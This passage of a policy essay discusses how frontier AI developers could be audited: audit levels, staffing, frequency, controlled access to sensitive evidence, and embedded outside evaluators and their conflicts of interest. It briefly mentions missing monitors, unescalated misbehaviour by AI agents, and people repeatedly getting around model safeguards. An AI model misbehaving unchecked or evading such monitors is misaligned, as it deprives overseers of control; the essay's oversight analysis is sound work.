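| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether committees, escalation rules and board oversight work | Slowly | Low | Low |

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, so a good result may not stay true for long. Outside evaluators already do some of these audits. Systems and governance receive much less assurance, and several of the failures of 2026 occurred there. A system audit could have found Anthropic's missing filters or OpenAI's missing monitors, and a governance audit could have found that OpenAI had no clear rule for escalating the agents' misbehaviour.

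Governance audits of AI developers may go out of date sooner than Gomez and colleagues expect. They expect these audits to stay accurate the longest because companies seldom change their structures, but Anthropic revised its policy four times between late February and early July 2026, and Google reorganised its AI leadership in August. An auditor who examined either company in the spring would soon have had to check whether its rules had changed.

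The second choice is how to staff internal audit. A company can employ all its auditors, hire an outside firm to do everything, or combine an internal head of audit with outside specialists. In-house staff make leaks less likely, but they may be less independent. Gomez and colleagues favour the combination, which seems right for a company that needs biologists, security experts and machine-learning researchers at different times. The internal head can decide which material each specialist sees and follow up after the specialists leave.

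Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company audited annually could release three models between audits. They also consider quarterly audits, quick reviews at short notice and continuous checks. Illinois requires only an annual audit, so a company would be wise to add a quick review whenever it releases a much more capable model or overrules its review group.

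The last choice is what auditors may read. Organisation charts and written policies are fairly safe to share but show only what is supposed to happen. Internal reports, staff interviews and incident records are more informative. Logs, code and full test results are the best evidence but the most damaging if they leak.

Gomez and colleagues list three ways to manage the most sensitive evidence. Under tiered access, different auditors can open different levels of material. In a clean room, auditors read the material in a controlled setting instead of taking copies away. A company can also limit how long auditors have access and how much they can open at once, so that a stolen password exposes less.

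With these measures, an auditor can confirm, without reading the dangerous procedure, that two virologists examined a finding. But someone who knows enough biology has to read the procedure to judge whether the virologists were right. Someone checking a nuclear finding may also need a security clearance. The head of audit should decide when full access is necessary, because the review group could otherwise hide its own mistakes by withholding the evidence.

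### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator also works inside the company, but answers to an outside organisation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for developers to accept such evaluators. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

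Giving outside evaluators lasting access could solve some of the problems with occasional reviews. The six outsiders who examined Google DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether the company had used it in its release decision. An embedded evaluator might attend the meeting where executives made that decision and hear who objected. METR's access to Anthropic's staff and data let it publicly challenge the company's conclusion about automated research.

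The usefulness of the commitments will depend on their terms. An evaluator who can watch a review group but needs permission to publish or to speak to the directors is a weak check on the company. The developer can also end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable. It could make this harder by including the evaluator in its SB 53 framework, which must already cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Giving the evaluator a right to explain any early departure to the board would also help.

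The appointment of Accenture, a large consulting firm, has raised the objection that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Consulting firms help clients adopt AI and may recommend or install the same developer's models. A harsh report could then lose the firm business worth much more than the evaluation fee.

The European code's definition of an independent external party would not necessarily exclude such a firm. It rules out anyone with "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, and requires the party to be free from the developer's control and have suitable conflict-of-interest policies. A consulting firm might earn $50 billion a year, including $200 million from work connected with one developer. That is 0.4 per cent of its income, so the firm hardly depends on the developer. But the partner in charge of that work may care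 a great deal about what the evaluators write.

A strict ban on other business would deal with this, but it would also leave fewer people who can do the job. Large firms have staff, secure offices and auditing experience, while specialist non-profits may know more about the models but have only a few dozen people. Non-profits also have ties to developers. METR accepts free use of OpenAI's models, and an organisation that studies the newest models has reason to avoid losing access to them.

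The objection still seems right for anyone whose verdict could delay a release. A consulting firm could give up its other work with the developer during the appointment and for a year or two afterwards. If it won't, the developer could still use its staff for narrower jobs, such as checking access logs, and leave judging whether a model is safe to an evaluator with less to lose. Either way, the developer should publish how much it pays the evaluator and what else the two sell to each other.
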